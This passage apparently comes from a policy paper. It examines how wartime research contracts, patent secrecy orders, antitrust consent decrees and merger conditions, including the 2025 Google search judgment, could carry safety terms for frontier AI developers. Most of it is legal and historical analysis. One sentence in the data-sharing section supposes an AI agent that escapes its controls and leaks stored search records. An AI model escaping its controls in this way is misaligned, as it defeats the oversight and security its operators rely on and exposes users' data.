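It is difficult to show that the contracts had a lasting effect, because OSRD chose contractors that were already good at research. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and the patents that came from them. They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, and calculated what share of a cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 OSRD had funded. Then they followed each cluster's patenting from 1930 to 1970, using this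 equation:

ln(patents in year t) = β_t × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places, and the year effect removes national booms and slumps. The coefficient β_t then shows whether heavily funded clusters had pulled ahead of lightly funded ones by year t.

Before 1940, patenting had not grown faster in the clusters that later received more funding from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Relative to prewar levels, a cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard had their radar laboratories, patenting in communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the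 war and then fell back to its old level. By 1965 it was more than ten times higher than before the war.

Much of this growth came from companies that moved in or started up nearby. The contractors do not account for it, and neither do patents that built directly on OSRD's inventions. The spending therefore seems to have changed the surrounding areas more than the contractors.

Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD chose projects for their immediate military use, not their commercial promise, and the matching trends before 1940 support this. They acknowledge that if inventors moved from a lightly funded county to a heavily funded one, the gap between the two would widen without any gain for the country. They answer this partly by showing that American patenting in OSRD's fields also rose relative to foreign patenting after the war. The estimates measure the effect of money and laboratories, and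 don't show which patent clause worked better.

Ten states received 90 percent of OSRD's spending, a concentration that helped Middlesex County but drew criticism at the time. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected that big companies and a few universities were getting the money and, in many cases, the patents.

### Orders to keep inventions secret

The wartime government could also impose secrecy on research, including research it had not funded. Under a law of July 1940, the Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and could withhold the patent for as long as necessary. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the roughly 11,200 orders the office issued, about one for every 25 applications. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed inventions could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. Inventors could not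 appeal, and a 1941 amendment made disclosure punishable by up to two years in prison.

The office lifted almost all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy. Among companies without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after controlling for technology and year. The gap came mostly from inventions that other people would have made three or four years later. Companies that received many orders also became less likely to patent in the affected technologies, and remained so until at least 1960.

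Small companies and those without a government customer suffered most. Gross found no such loss of citations for OSRD contractors, which could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. He can't be sure that the affected companies invented less, because some may have relied on trade secrets instead of patents. He thinks this explanation is less likely, since large companies could switch to trade secrets more easily but reacted less.

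The secrecy orders kept the technology hidden. Gross found that words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in books and other patents only in 1945, when the orders ended. In 1951 Congress made secrecy orders expire after a year unless an agency renewed them, and gave inventors a way to appeal. A contract that restricts what an AI developer may publish could include the same two protections.

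### Rubber and the postponed antitrust suits

In 1942 the war brought officials who enforced antitrust law into conflict with officials who needed weapons. Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of ExxonMobil, had shared patents with the German chemical company IG Farben through a joint company called Jasco. Their agreement allowed Farben to refuse licenses for buna, a synthetic rubber. According to testimony reported in The New Republic, Standard sent Farben information about butyl, Standard's own new rubber, in 1938, while the German government was still refusing to release buna. Japan later cut off most of America's supply of natural rubber.

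On 19 December 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American owners of synthetic-rubber patents pooled them in the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. Time mostly credited "nudges from the Department of Justice". The department then prepared to sue Standard Oil, which signed a consent decree on 25 March 1942. The decree made the patents royalty-free for the rest of the war, and the defendants paid $50,000 in fines in a related criminal case.

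The next day, according to the patent blog IPBiz (2005), Thurman Arnold, head of the Antitrust Division, told a Senate committee that the Farben agreement had caused the rubber shortage. Time's *U.S. At War* reported that the committee's chairman, Harry Truman, shouted "Treason!" Standard's president, William Farish, was still trying to clear the company's name that August.

The decree bound Standard to concessions it had made three months earlier. It did little to ease the rubber shortage because the patents were no longer the main obstacle. Jesse Jones, who ran the government's rubber program, admitted to Congress that he would miss his target of 400,000 tons by mid-1943 and had signed contracts for less than half that amount. Production rose sharply after the government paid for about 50 plants and bought what they made, and it passed 700,000 tons in 1945.

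Rubber Reserve was both owner and customer, so it could insist on terms that the Army rarely sought. Its research contracts let it open any resulting invention to the whole industry, so that no company could strengthen its own patents at public expense.

Other war producers persuaded the government to delay antitrust cases. On 20 March 1942, five days before the Standard decree, Roosevelt approved an arrangement between the Justice Department and the secretaries of War and the Navy. If a secretary found that an antitrust case would interfere with war production, the department would postpone it. Congress then suspended the time limit for antitrust prosecutions until mid-1945 so that the postponed cases would not expire.

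One of the postponed suits concerned General Electric's control of the electric lamp market. The government filed it in 1941, won it in 1949, and in 1953 obtained an order that made the company give up its lamp patents to the public. The postponement let General Electric keep its patents for several more years but did not prevent the order. If officials suspend a case against an AI developer because the military needs its models, they should also suspend the statute of limitations, as Congress did in 1942.

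### Western Electric at Sandia

In May 1949, four months after the government sued to break up the Bell System, President Truman asked AT&T to run the Sandia laboratory in Albuquerque, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, accepted, but pointed out that the lawsuit threatened the combination of factory and laboratory that the government wanted to hire. Western Electric managed Sandia from that November until 1993 and was paid only its costs.

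At Sandia the government paid for all the research, owned the buildings, was the only customer and could inspect whatever it liked. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also barred patents on inventions that were useful only for atomic weapons. In these conditions a contractor would do safety work that had no commercial market. Sandia's engineers developed coded locks that stopped anyone from arming a weapon without authorization. From 1968 they also had to keep the chance that a weapon would detonate accidentally to no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in a fire, crash or other accident.

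The engineers built new safety devices to meet the standard. In 1974 a Sandia vice president urged the government to refit or retire older bombs that lacked them. Sandia had found and reported the danger, but only the government could pay to remove it, and the work took years because the armed services had other uses for the money. One missile without the new devices stayed on alert aboard bombers until 1990.

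### Missiles, Apollo and the price of chips

Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit, a chip that combines many electronic components on one piece of silicon, largely with their own money in 1958 and 1959, though people often credit military and space contracts with creating it. The Army and the Air Force were then funding rival ways to shrink electronics at RCA and Westinghouse, and neither approach succeeded.

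Government orders mattered more than government research money. The Air Force needed chips for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) needed them for the Apollo spacecraft's computer. John Tilton's 1971 study of the semiconductor industry, *International Diffusion of Technology*, gives these figures for American production:

| Year | Output | Average price | Government share |
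|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

Dividing the value of output by the price per chip gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Manufacturers learned to waste fewer chips as they made more, and the government was willing to pay $50 per chip when hardly anyone else would. But Fairchild also cut its prices sharply to win commercial customers, and chips would probably have become cheap eventually without the missiles. As prices fell, the government lost its leverage. Its purchases grew from $4 million to about $115 million in six years, but by 1968 a manufacturer could turn it down and still have most of the market. The government has even less leverage as a buyer over today's AI developers, which sell mainly to private customers.

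While the government's share was high, its demands for reliability changed how companies worked. According to Christophe Lécuyer's history *Making Silicon Valley* (2006), the contractor for the first Minuteman's electronics set a failure rate for Fairchild's transistors and required far more thorough testing than commercial customers did, but left Fairchild to work out how to meet that rate. Some transistors failed because loose particles got inside. This gave Fairchild a strong reason to adopt the planar process, which sealed the silicon's surface under a layer of oxide and later made Fairchild's integrated circuits possible.

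Fairchild was much warier of research contracts. It generally preferred to sell the government finished parts and pay for its own research, so that it could choose the projects and own the results. So a company that refuses research money can still accept strict tests of its product.

### Making suppliers share designs with rivals

Military buyers disliked depending on one supplier, whose factory might burn down or fall behind, or who might raise prices. For important components they often insisted on a second source, another company that could make an interchangeable part. The inventor then had to license its design, and often supply drawings and teach its rival the manufacturing process. Fairchild's circuit went into the early Apollo computers, but Philco made most of the chips for the later version that flew to the Moon. In the 1980s the Navy had General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas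 exchange their designs for parts of the Tomahawk cruise missile, so that each could build all of it. The Navy then divided each year's order according to their bids.

The buyer that demanded the license also promised orders to the licensee. This went further than the 1956 decree, which opened Bell's patents but left rivals without customers for telephone equipment.

Suppliers accepted second sources only while they needed the buyer. In the early 1980s IBM, a private customer, insisted on a second manufacturer for the Intel processors in its personal computers, so Intel shared its designs with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). By the mid-1980s Intel's chips were the industry standard. Intel refused to share the design of its next chip, the 386, and the two companies spent years in arbitration and court. An AI developer would have even more reason to refuse, because a second source for a model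 would need its weights.

### What inspectors could check

Companies that wanted classified work had to sign a standard security agreement with the Defense Department. It required them to follow a manual that specified who could enter a building, how to store documents and when to report a loss. Government inspectors visited regularly, and a company that failed an inspection could lose its clearance and therefore all its classified contracts. These rules were among the easiest Cold War terms to enforce because inspectors could check compliance directly, for example by seeing whether a safe was locked.

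Officials could also misuse these rules. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his job in 1953 when the Navy withdrew his clearance, partly because of statements from informants he never got to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized officials to withdraw clearances this way.

Inventions were much harder to inspect than safes. Under the long-form clause and its successors, the government relied on contractors to report what their staff had invented. *The Government Patent Register* (Gross and Sampat 2024) used administrative records to identify government-funded patents. Many of those owned by private organizations could not be recognized as government-funded from the patents alone.

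Terms for AI developers divide in a similar way. A duty to keep model weights on guarded computers resembles a security rule, because an inspector can examine the computers and their access logs. A duty to report every dangerous ability a model shows is more like the duty to report inventions, because the developer will usually know first, and officials who run no tests of their own may never learn what it left out.

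## What an antitrust settlement may lawfully contain

An antitrust settlement may lawfully include a safety term if the government's complaint connects the term to competition. The connection must be closer if a judge imposes the term after a trial than if the parties negotiate it. A company deciding whether to settle will compare the offer with what a judge could order if it lost.

### What a judge can order after a trial

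Courts can order drastic antitrust remedies. In *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that made Ford sell the Autolite spark plug business, which it had bought from an independent manufacturer, and barred it from making spark plugs for ten years. The order was meant to restore a market in which independent companies could compete to supply Ford. The Court had held in *United States v. du Pont & Co.* (1961) that judges must order relief that restores competition, even if it harms private interests, but may not order relief to punish.

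In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, restated that a monopoly remedy should end the illegal monopoly, deny the company what it gained from the violation and prevent practices likely to create a monopoly again. The court threw out an order to split Microsoft in two, partly because the trial judge had not adequately explained it.

None of these cases concerned safety, but a group of lawsuits over smog came close. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution-control equipment. According to the trial court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, the parties settled after eight months of negotiation. Because the settlement did nothing about cars already on the road, twenty-two states and several cities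 and counties sued for an order requiring the companies to fit pollution controls to those cars, free or at a reduced price.

In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to make carmakers refit old cars (Duniway 1976). Duniway wrote that an antitrust injunction can end illegal conduct, deprive violators of its benefits or restore competition. Refitting old cars would do none of these, because the states had admitted that the conspiracy ended in 1969, that the carmakers were now "competing like crazy" on pollution control, and that the remaining harm was environmental. Duniway rejected the states' suggested program to test car emissions for the same reason.

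A judge would probably treat an AI developer the same way. If the government proved that Google had illegally monopolized online search, for example, it could not get an order requiring safety tests of Gemini just because the tests would make the public safer.

The ruling leaves some room for safety obligations. The states had sued under a section of the Clayton Act meant for private parties, and Duniway did not decide how far the federal government's power to seek remedies extends. He also accepted that an order to stop a continuing violation may serve other ends. He cited a case in which a court could forbid estate agents to conspire to keep Black buyers out of certain areas, even though the order would also advance civil rights. By the same reasoning, if AI developers were still agreeing to withhold safety tests, a judge could order them to stop.

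### Why a settlement can go further

The rule for negotiated decrees comes from a dispute about promotions in the Cleveland fire department. An association of Black and Hispanic firefighters sued the city for discrimination, and the city agreed to a four-year plan that reserved some promotions for minority candidates. The firefighters' union objected, arguing that a consent decree is a court order and that, under the Civil Rights Act, no court order could benefit people who had not personally suffered discrimination.

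In *Local No. 93 v. Cleveland* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decree without deciding whether a judge could have imposed the same plan after a trial. The obligations in a consent decree come from the parties' agreement, so a limit on what judges may impose does not automatically limit what the parties may accept. But a federal court does not exist to register private bargains, and a decree must therefore pass three tests:

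- It must arise from, and help to resolve, a dispute within the court's subject-matter jurisdiction.
- It must come "within the general scope of the case made by the pleadings".
- It must further the objectives of the law on which the plaintiff based the complaint.

The parties to an antitrust settlement may not agree to actions that violate antitrust law, or impose duties on anyone who has not consented. An objector that joins the case can present evidence against the decree but cannot veto it.

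A decree within the "general scope" of a broad complaint can contain a great deal. The Court relied partly on *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1928), which concerned a 1920 decree in which the largest meatpackers agreed to stay out of the trade in 114 other food products, including fish, fruit and vegetables. The government had accused them of extending their monopoly from meat into other foods, so the ban had a basis in the complaint. When the packers later asked the courts to declare the decree void, Justice Louis Brandeis refused, largely because they had consented to it.

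New legislation can be grounds for modifying a decree even though the parties consented to it. In a 1961 case about railroad unions, the Supreme Court held that a judge must be free to modify a consent decree when a change in the law puts the decree's terms in conflict with the statute's objectives. If Congress amended the antitrust laws to let AI developers coordinate their safety work, a developer could cite that case to seek release from a term that forbade it.

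### How a judge reviews a Justice Department settlement

The Tunney Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2011), adds to these tests a public review procedure that includes 60 days of notice and comment.

1. The department files the proposed decree with the court, releases any documents it considered "determinative" and places summaries in newspapers.
2. With the decree it files a competitive impact statement. This describes the alleged violation, the relief and its expected effect on competition, the remedies still open to private plaintiffs, and the alternatives that officials considered.
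3. Within ten days of the filing, each defendant lists its contacts with federal officials about the proposal, including those by lobbyists. It may omit conversations that its lawyers of record, alone, had with the Justice Department.
4. After the department has answered the public comments, the judge may hear witnesses, appoint experts or ask any government agency for advice before ruling on the public interest, but need not hold an evidentiary hearing.

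The competitive impact statement would be the hardest document to write for a safety settlement, because officials must use it to explain "any unusual circumstances" behind any provision. They would have to say publicly how a testing requirement, for example, helps competition. The judge could then ask CAISI whether the tests would work.

The Act can also apply when the parties want to weaken a decree. In 1981 the judge in the carmakers' case withdrew his approval of an agreement not to renew the decree because the parties had not followed the Tunney Act, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1982). An administration that disliked a safety term might therefore have to give notice and take comments before agreeing to drop it.

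Judges have limited power to ask for a different settlement. In 1995 Judge Stanley Sporkin rejected a decree between the government and Microsoft, partly because it ignored accusations he had read in a book about the company, such as that Microsoft announced products long before they were ready to keep customers from buying a competitor's. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (Silberman, 1995). Silberman wrote that a judge may not invent a larger case and measure the decree against it, because only the government decides what to allege, and that weak terms may simply reflect a weak case. The decree had only to fall "within the reaches of the public interest", and a judge should refuse one that appeared to make "a mockery of judicial power". Silberman still expected judges to insist on clear wording, examine how the government would enforce the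 terms and hesitate if the decree would injure third parties.

Many lower courts then treated "mockery" as the whole test. *Mocking the Public Interest* (2012), an article in a Vermont law review, calls this a serious threat to enforcement, because judicial review deters bad settlements and lets courts reject them. Congress had responded in *Public Law 108-237* (2004), which declared that limiting judges to the mockery question misconstrued the Tunney Act. The Act now says judges "shall" consider the listed factors, where it used to say "may", and the list includes whether the terms are ambiguous. But Congress also narrowed what else judges may weigh, from "any other considerations" bearing on the adequacy of a decree to "any other competitive considerations".

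The amendments changed less than their supporters hoped. According to an account on the legal site Mondaq, the court in a case about two telephone mergers agreed that it could no longer use "mockery" as the general standard but held that it still could not look beyond the complaint. Kowarski, Eichelberger and May (2026) reported in *HPE settlement judge cites limited power to shape US DOJ antitrust settlements* that the judge who approved a disputed merger settlement in August 2026 also stressed that a court cannot make the Justice Department keep litigating.

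Most of this case law concerns settlements that critics thought too weak. Critics of a safety term would instead argue that the settlement does more than the case justifies, and the guidance on that objection is mixed. Judges must consider the effect of a decree "upon the public generally", which could include the benefit of having fewer dangerous models. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit also read the earlier version of the Act as letting judges consider factors outside antitrust. But the 2004 wording emphasizes competition, and *Local No. 93* requires the term to further the antitrust laws, whatever else it does. A judge could probably count safety in favor of a term that also helps competition, but probably could not approve a term for its safety benefits alone.

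### What the FTC can require

The FTC enforces a statute that forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. If a company contests an order, an appeals court will leave the choice of remedy to the Commission unless the remedy has "no reasonable relation" to the unlawful practices, under *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946). The Commission may also forbid similar conduct that the company has not yet tried, a technique lawyers call fencing-in.

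A company that signs a consent order gives up its right to that appeal. Since the FTC settles without a judge, the commissioners in practice decide for themselves whether a term is related to the violation, subject only to public comment. In 1999 the Commission cut the comment period from 60 days to 30 because, Rijo notes, it thought the longer period delayed its orders.

The FTC's privacy cases suggest how an order could require outside testing. Its 2011 order against Google over Buzz, a social network, required privacy audits for 20 years. The audits were related to the violation because the Commission had accused Google of misleading users about privacy. The Commission would have an equally good basis for ordering independent safety tests if it accused a developer of lying about its own test results. But that would be a consumer protection case. If the complaint were only about competition,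 a testing requirement would need a different link to the alleged violation.

The Commission's orders must also be specific. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order that required LabMD, a company that tested medical samples, to maintain a "reasonable" data security program, because a court could not tell what would violate the order. An order requiring a developer to take reasonable care with dangerous models could be challenged on the same ground.

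### Four draft terms

**Licensing a security technique to rivals** is the easiest term to defend. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had developed a way to detect theft of model weights. The complaint would have to allege that they shared it among themselves while agreeing to keep it from smaller developers. Licensing would then undo the agreement's effect. A judge could order it even after a trial, since the Supreme Court has approved compulsory patent licenses as antitrust remedies.

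The carmakers' settlement is a direct precedent. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) required each manufacturer to license certain pollution-control patents, royalty-free, to anyone who asked. These patents predated the 1969 settlement, and the companies had licensed them to each other under a 1955 agreement. The trade association also had to give the Environmental Protection Agency technical reports that the companies had prepared or exchanged under that agreement.

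A case against one developer would be harder, because a company may usually refuse to share its inventions. The complaint would have to show that the developer used the technique to gain or keep a monopoly, for example by supplying it only to customers who also bought its cloud services.

A settlement could require independent testing before release, but most antitrust complaints would not support that requirement. A complaint could support it by alleging that developers had agreed to limit their tests or postpone safeguards. The carmakers' judgment forbade agreements "to delay installation" of pollution controls, and the same reasoning applies to agreements to delay safety tests. If each developer had to hire its own outside tester under the settlement, none could rely on the others to do as little as possible. Alternatively, the government could allege that a developer had kept its dominance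 by deceiving customers about its test results. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar theory in 2001, when it held that Microsoft had acted illegally by misleading software developers about its programming tools.

A complaint that concerned only exclusive contracts with cloud companies would not be enough to support a safety term. A judge might approve the term anyway, because neither party would object or appeal, but a drafter should not rely on the judge failing to notice. The term should also not give several developers a common release date, because a shared 30-day wait would look like the coordinated delay that the carmakers had to give up. Each company's deadline should be based on its own release plans.

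**A duty to report incidents** would be easiest to defend if it supported another term of the settlement. Bell and the carmakers both had to submit written reports on any matter covered by their judgments when the department asked. If a decree required Anthropic to test its models, it could also require Anthropic to report what went wrong in the tests.

A standalone duty would need its own allegation in the complaint. The carmakers' judgment barred the companies from agreeing not to file individual statements with the agencies that set emission and safety standards. A complaint alleging that AI developers had agreed to hide incidents from officials would support an order requiring each developer to report its own incidents. The drafter must also decide who may see the reports. The carmakers' judgment let the Justice Department share what it learned with other parts of the executive branch,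 which would include CAISI, but generally barred it from sharing the material with anyone else.

**A cap on training scale** would almost certainly fail. A decree might, for example, forbid OpenAI to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations. Antitrust law aims to give customers more and better products, and the cap would deny them a better one. A cap on one developer would also give its rivals an unearned advantage, while a cap on several would have the court enforce an output limit that the companies could not lawfully have agreed among themselves.

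The ten-year ban on Ford shows that a court can stop a company from making a product, but the ban was meant to give other manufacturers room to compete. A developer that had bought up most of the supply of advanced chips through exclusive contracts might likewise have to accept a temporary limit on how many it could reserve. Its rivals would then use the chips to train large models of their own, which would help competition but do little to reduce the total amount of training.

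### The objection that this is regulation without legislation

Critics can fairly ask why antitrust officials should use settlements to impose safety rules that Congress has not passed. In an earlier stage of the smog litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (1973) said that the antitrust laws were not "a panacea to cure all the ills that befall our citizenry". Duniway, on appeal, relied on a Supreme Court ruling that the words "public interest" in a regulatory statute take their meaning from that statute's purposes. In *Antitrust and AI*, Holyoak (2025), writing as an FTC commissioner, argued that the two agencies are "antitrust enforcers, not regulators". She warned that officials who decide what features AI products should have are more likely to dampen innovation than to achieve the result they want.

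Settlements make the problem worse because they can escape the usual checks. A company that fears a break-up may accept almost any other condition, the judge defers to the government, and nobody who dislikes the result can block it. During the Microsoft hearings, the government's lawyer told Judge Sporkin that she would file a case on the other practices he mentioned if she had one. He replied, "you don't have to have a case." An official who wanted to use a settlement as a substitute for legislation would also be assuming that the government doesn't need a case.

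Supporters can reply that Congress has endorsed consent decrees, set a public procedure for them and strengthened it in 2004 without requiring each term to match what a judge could order after trial. They can add that the companies consented. These are good answers to the claim that such terms are always unlawful, but they only weakly address the complaint about pressure, since a company's consent means less when the alternative is a break-up.

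The objection is partly right. Under *Local No. 93*, a judge should refuse a testing term if the complaint has nothing to do with testing. But if developers had agreed not to test their models, an order that made them test independently would be ordinary antitrust enforcement, and the gain in safety would not make it illegitimate. So anyone who wants a safety term has to start well before the negotiations, when officials decide what to investigate, and the investigation has to find evidence that a developer harmed competition in a way the term would repair.

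## Which legal cases could carry a safety term

The federal antitrust cases against large technology companies in late 2026 concern search, advertising, smartphones, online retail and social networks, not the safety of AI models. Google is the defendant in two of them and trains Gemini, so its search case has come closest to regulating a frontier developer. State officials went further on safety in 2025, when two attorneys general set safety terms for OpenAI without an antitrust case.

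### How the Google search judgment reaches Gemini

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. After a second trial, on remedies, he issued the *Final Judgment* (2025) on 5 December. Google did not agree to the judgment's terms, so each one had to help restore competition.

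Generative AI entered the case because the plaintiffs expected Google to use it to protect its search monopoly, as the Justice Department (2025) explained in a revised proposal that March. The judgment covers any product that uses generative AI and whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. It gives the Gemini app as an example.

Google can't require a phone maker to install Gemini as a condition of licensing Google's app store, and it can't pay the phone maker to keep a rival's chatbot off the device. Any contract in which Google pays for Gemini's placement must end within a year. Google can still pay Apple to make Gemini the default in Siri, but it can't make the payment depend on Apple doing the same in Safari, and Apple must remain free to promote ChatGPT.

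Google (2025) told Judge Mehta that the plaintiffs' definitions would cover too many of its products. Mehta rejected "the relaxed injunctive relief" that the company proposed for generative AI, according to May (2025) in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google*.

These terms all govern how Google distributes Gemini, and none covers how Google trains, tests or secures it. The definition would also suit a safety term badly. A version of Gemini that only Google's staff use is not a product that Google offers, and a tool that only writes code may not count as one that answers general questions. A safety term would need a definition based on what a model can do or how much computing power was used to train it.

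### What Google must share, and with whom

The judgment also makes Google share data with "qualified competitors" at marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying each additional unit. Google must supply basic facts about every page in its web index, including each page's address and spam score and the dates Google first saw and last visited it. It must also supply the records of user behavior behind GLUE and RankEmbed, two systems that help rank its results. It has to provide the user data at least twice, and the judge will set the exact number. Google does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models.

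Qualified competitors can also get Google's search results for five years. In the first year they may use them for up to 40 percent of their American queries, and the cap then falls to encourage them to build their own search engines. Only searches by human users in the United States qualify. The judgment excludes "synthetic queries", which probably rules out searches that an AI agent generates on its own.

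A provider of a generative AI product counts as a competitor, so OpenAI or Anthropic could apply for all this. An applicant has to meet four conditions:

- It must meet data security standards that the technical committee, a group of five outside experts, recommends and the plaintiffs approve.
- It must accept regular security and privacy audits by the committee.
- It must show the plaintiffs a plan to invest and compete in, or with, the markets for search or search advertising.
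- It must not pose a risk to the national security of the United States.

The company must requalify every year. It may not sell the data or pass it on without permission, and may use it only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or a generative AI product.

These conditions are the most useful part of the judgment for someone drafting safety terms, because they impose duties on companies that the government never sued. If OpenAI qualified and used the records to improve ChatGPT's answers, the committee could audit how OpenAI protected them. The committee's standards could reasonably cover AI agents with access to the computers that stored the records, since an agent that escaped its controls might leak millions of searches. But the committee couldn't use the audits to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because that has nothing to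 do with protecting Google's data.

The national security condition most obviously affects Chinese developers, but its wording is not limited to foreign companies. The judgment sets no test for a national security risk and names no agency to assess one. An administration in a dispute with an American developer could try to use the condition to exclude that developer. The Bell decree was more precise because it denied technical information only to foreign and foreign-controlled companies.

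### The plan to make Google sell its AI investments

The plaintiffs' first proposal, in November 2024, would have gone much further into the AI industry by making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, mainly its stake of about 14 percent in Anthropic. Anthropic warned the court that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. The plaintiffs dropped the idea in March 2025 after evidence from AI companies persuaded them that it might have unintended consequences.

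The plaintiffs asked instead that Google notify them before making new AI investments. The Justice Department (2025) defended this request in a May brief, arguing that Google's search business gave it an advantage in generative AI and that notice would not threaten innovation. The final judgment does not require such notice.

The sale would have hurt Anthropic most, though it was not a defendant and had done nothing wrong. A notice requirement would have hurt Anthropic much less and given officials early warning when Google was gaining influence over another developer. Anyone drafting access or ownership terms should check which other developers depend on the defendant, as the plaintiffs eventually did.

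### The disputes of 2026

The judgment took effect in early February 2026 and will last six years unless the court changes that. Both sides have appealed. Google announced its appeal in January, along with its request to pause some of the remedies while the appeal is pending (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*).

The plaintiffs' cross-appeal challenges Mehta's refusal to stop Google from paying for default placement. According to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), they argue that he made a legal error by never determining whether a ban was needed. The states add that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, argued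 in *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that the existing remedies had already proved too weak.

The Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October. The department and Google have jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The two sides have also fought over how to carry out the judgment. By May they were arguing about how much Google could see of the information that other companies gave the technical committee, according to the Justice Department and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026). In October Google complained to the court that the enforcers' demands went beyond the court's order, as reported in Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Mehta had left much to be decided later, including privacy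 safeguards, license templates and how many times Google must hand over user data. Leaving details open lets officials adapt a term, but it also gives the company many more chances to contest it.

If the parties settled the appeals, they could in theory add a safety term. They would have trouble justifying it under *Local No. 93*, because a requirement such as testing Gemini's ability to attack computer networks has nothing to do with how Google kept its dominance in search. The case is well suited to access terms and security rules that protect shared data, but poorly suited to other terms.

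### The advertising case

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the technology used to sell advertising space on websites. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange, AdX, and DFP, the software that publishers use to manage their advertising space.

In September 2026 she refused. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026), she ordered Google to integrate its products closely with those of its rivals. The department called this substantial relief, but Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that it changes very little for Google's monopolies.

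A safety term for AI models has even less connection to advertising software than to search. The Google ad tech ruling matters to safety advocates mainly because it weakens the government's threat of a breakup. The antitrust agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. A company that expects a judge to order only access and interoperability has less reason to accept a safety term to avoid a breakup.

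The agencies still have trials ahead against Amazon and Apple. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but the case against it concerns its online store, and the one against Apple concerns smartphones. Neither case offers an obvious basis for requiring tests of AI models.

### Mergers and partnerships

Merger review gives officials leverage before a deal closes. Companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. An agency that objects can sue to block the deal or settle on conditions, and a buyer with a closing date to meet often prefers conditions to a year in court.

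Frontier developers have mostly avoided this by raising money through partnerships. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff gathered information for it using the Commission's power to demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing.

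The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares of the developers' revenue or equity, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had committed to spend much of the money on those companies' cloud services. The staff worried that these deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical information. The report did not conclude that any of the deals was illegal.

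Barnett (2026), the critic of compulsory licensing, argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that regulators are looking for a problem that probably doesn't exist. He sees the partnerships between large platforms and AI developers as an efficient division of labor. The platforms supply money and computing power, the developers supply expertise, and the money helps independent developers enter a market they might not otherwise afford. He adds that developers usually work with several platforms, so no single partner can easily shut out the others' products. He compares regulators who act before any harm appears to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

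Events since the FTC's study mostly support him on exclusivity. OpenAI once had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft, but the companies loosened that arrangement in 2025, and Anthropic added Microsoft to its existing partners, Amazon and Google. His argument is weaker on the exchange of sensitive information, because a developer that works with three cloud companies may let all three learn about its systems.

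That exchange is the best opportunity to add a safety obligation. In 2019 the FTC let Staples, the office supply company, buy the wholesaler Essendant on condition that it restrict access to sensitive information about Essendant's other customers. A settlement over an AI partnership could similarly stop an investor's staff from seeing a developer's unreleased models, unless they needed access to run the computers. This would protect competition by preventing the investor from copying its partner, and it would also leave fewer people able to steal the models.

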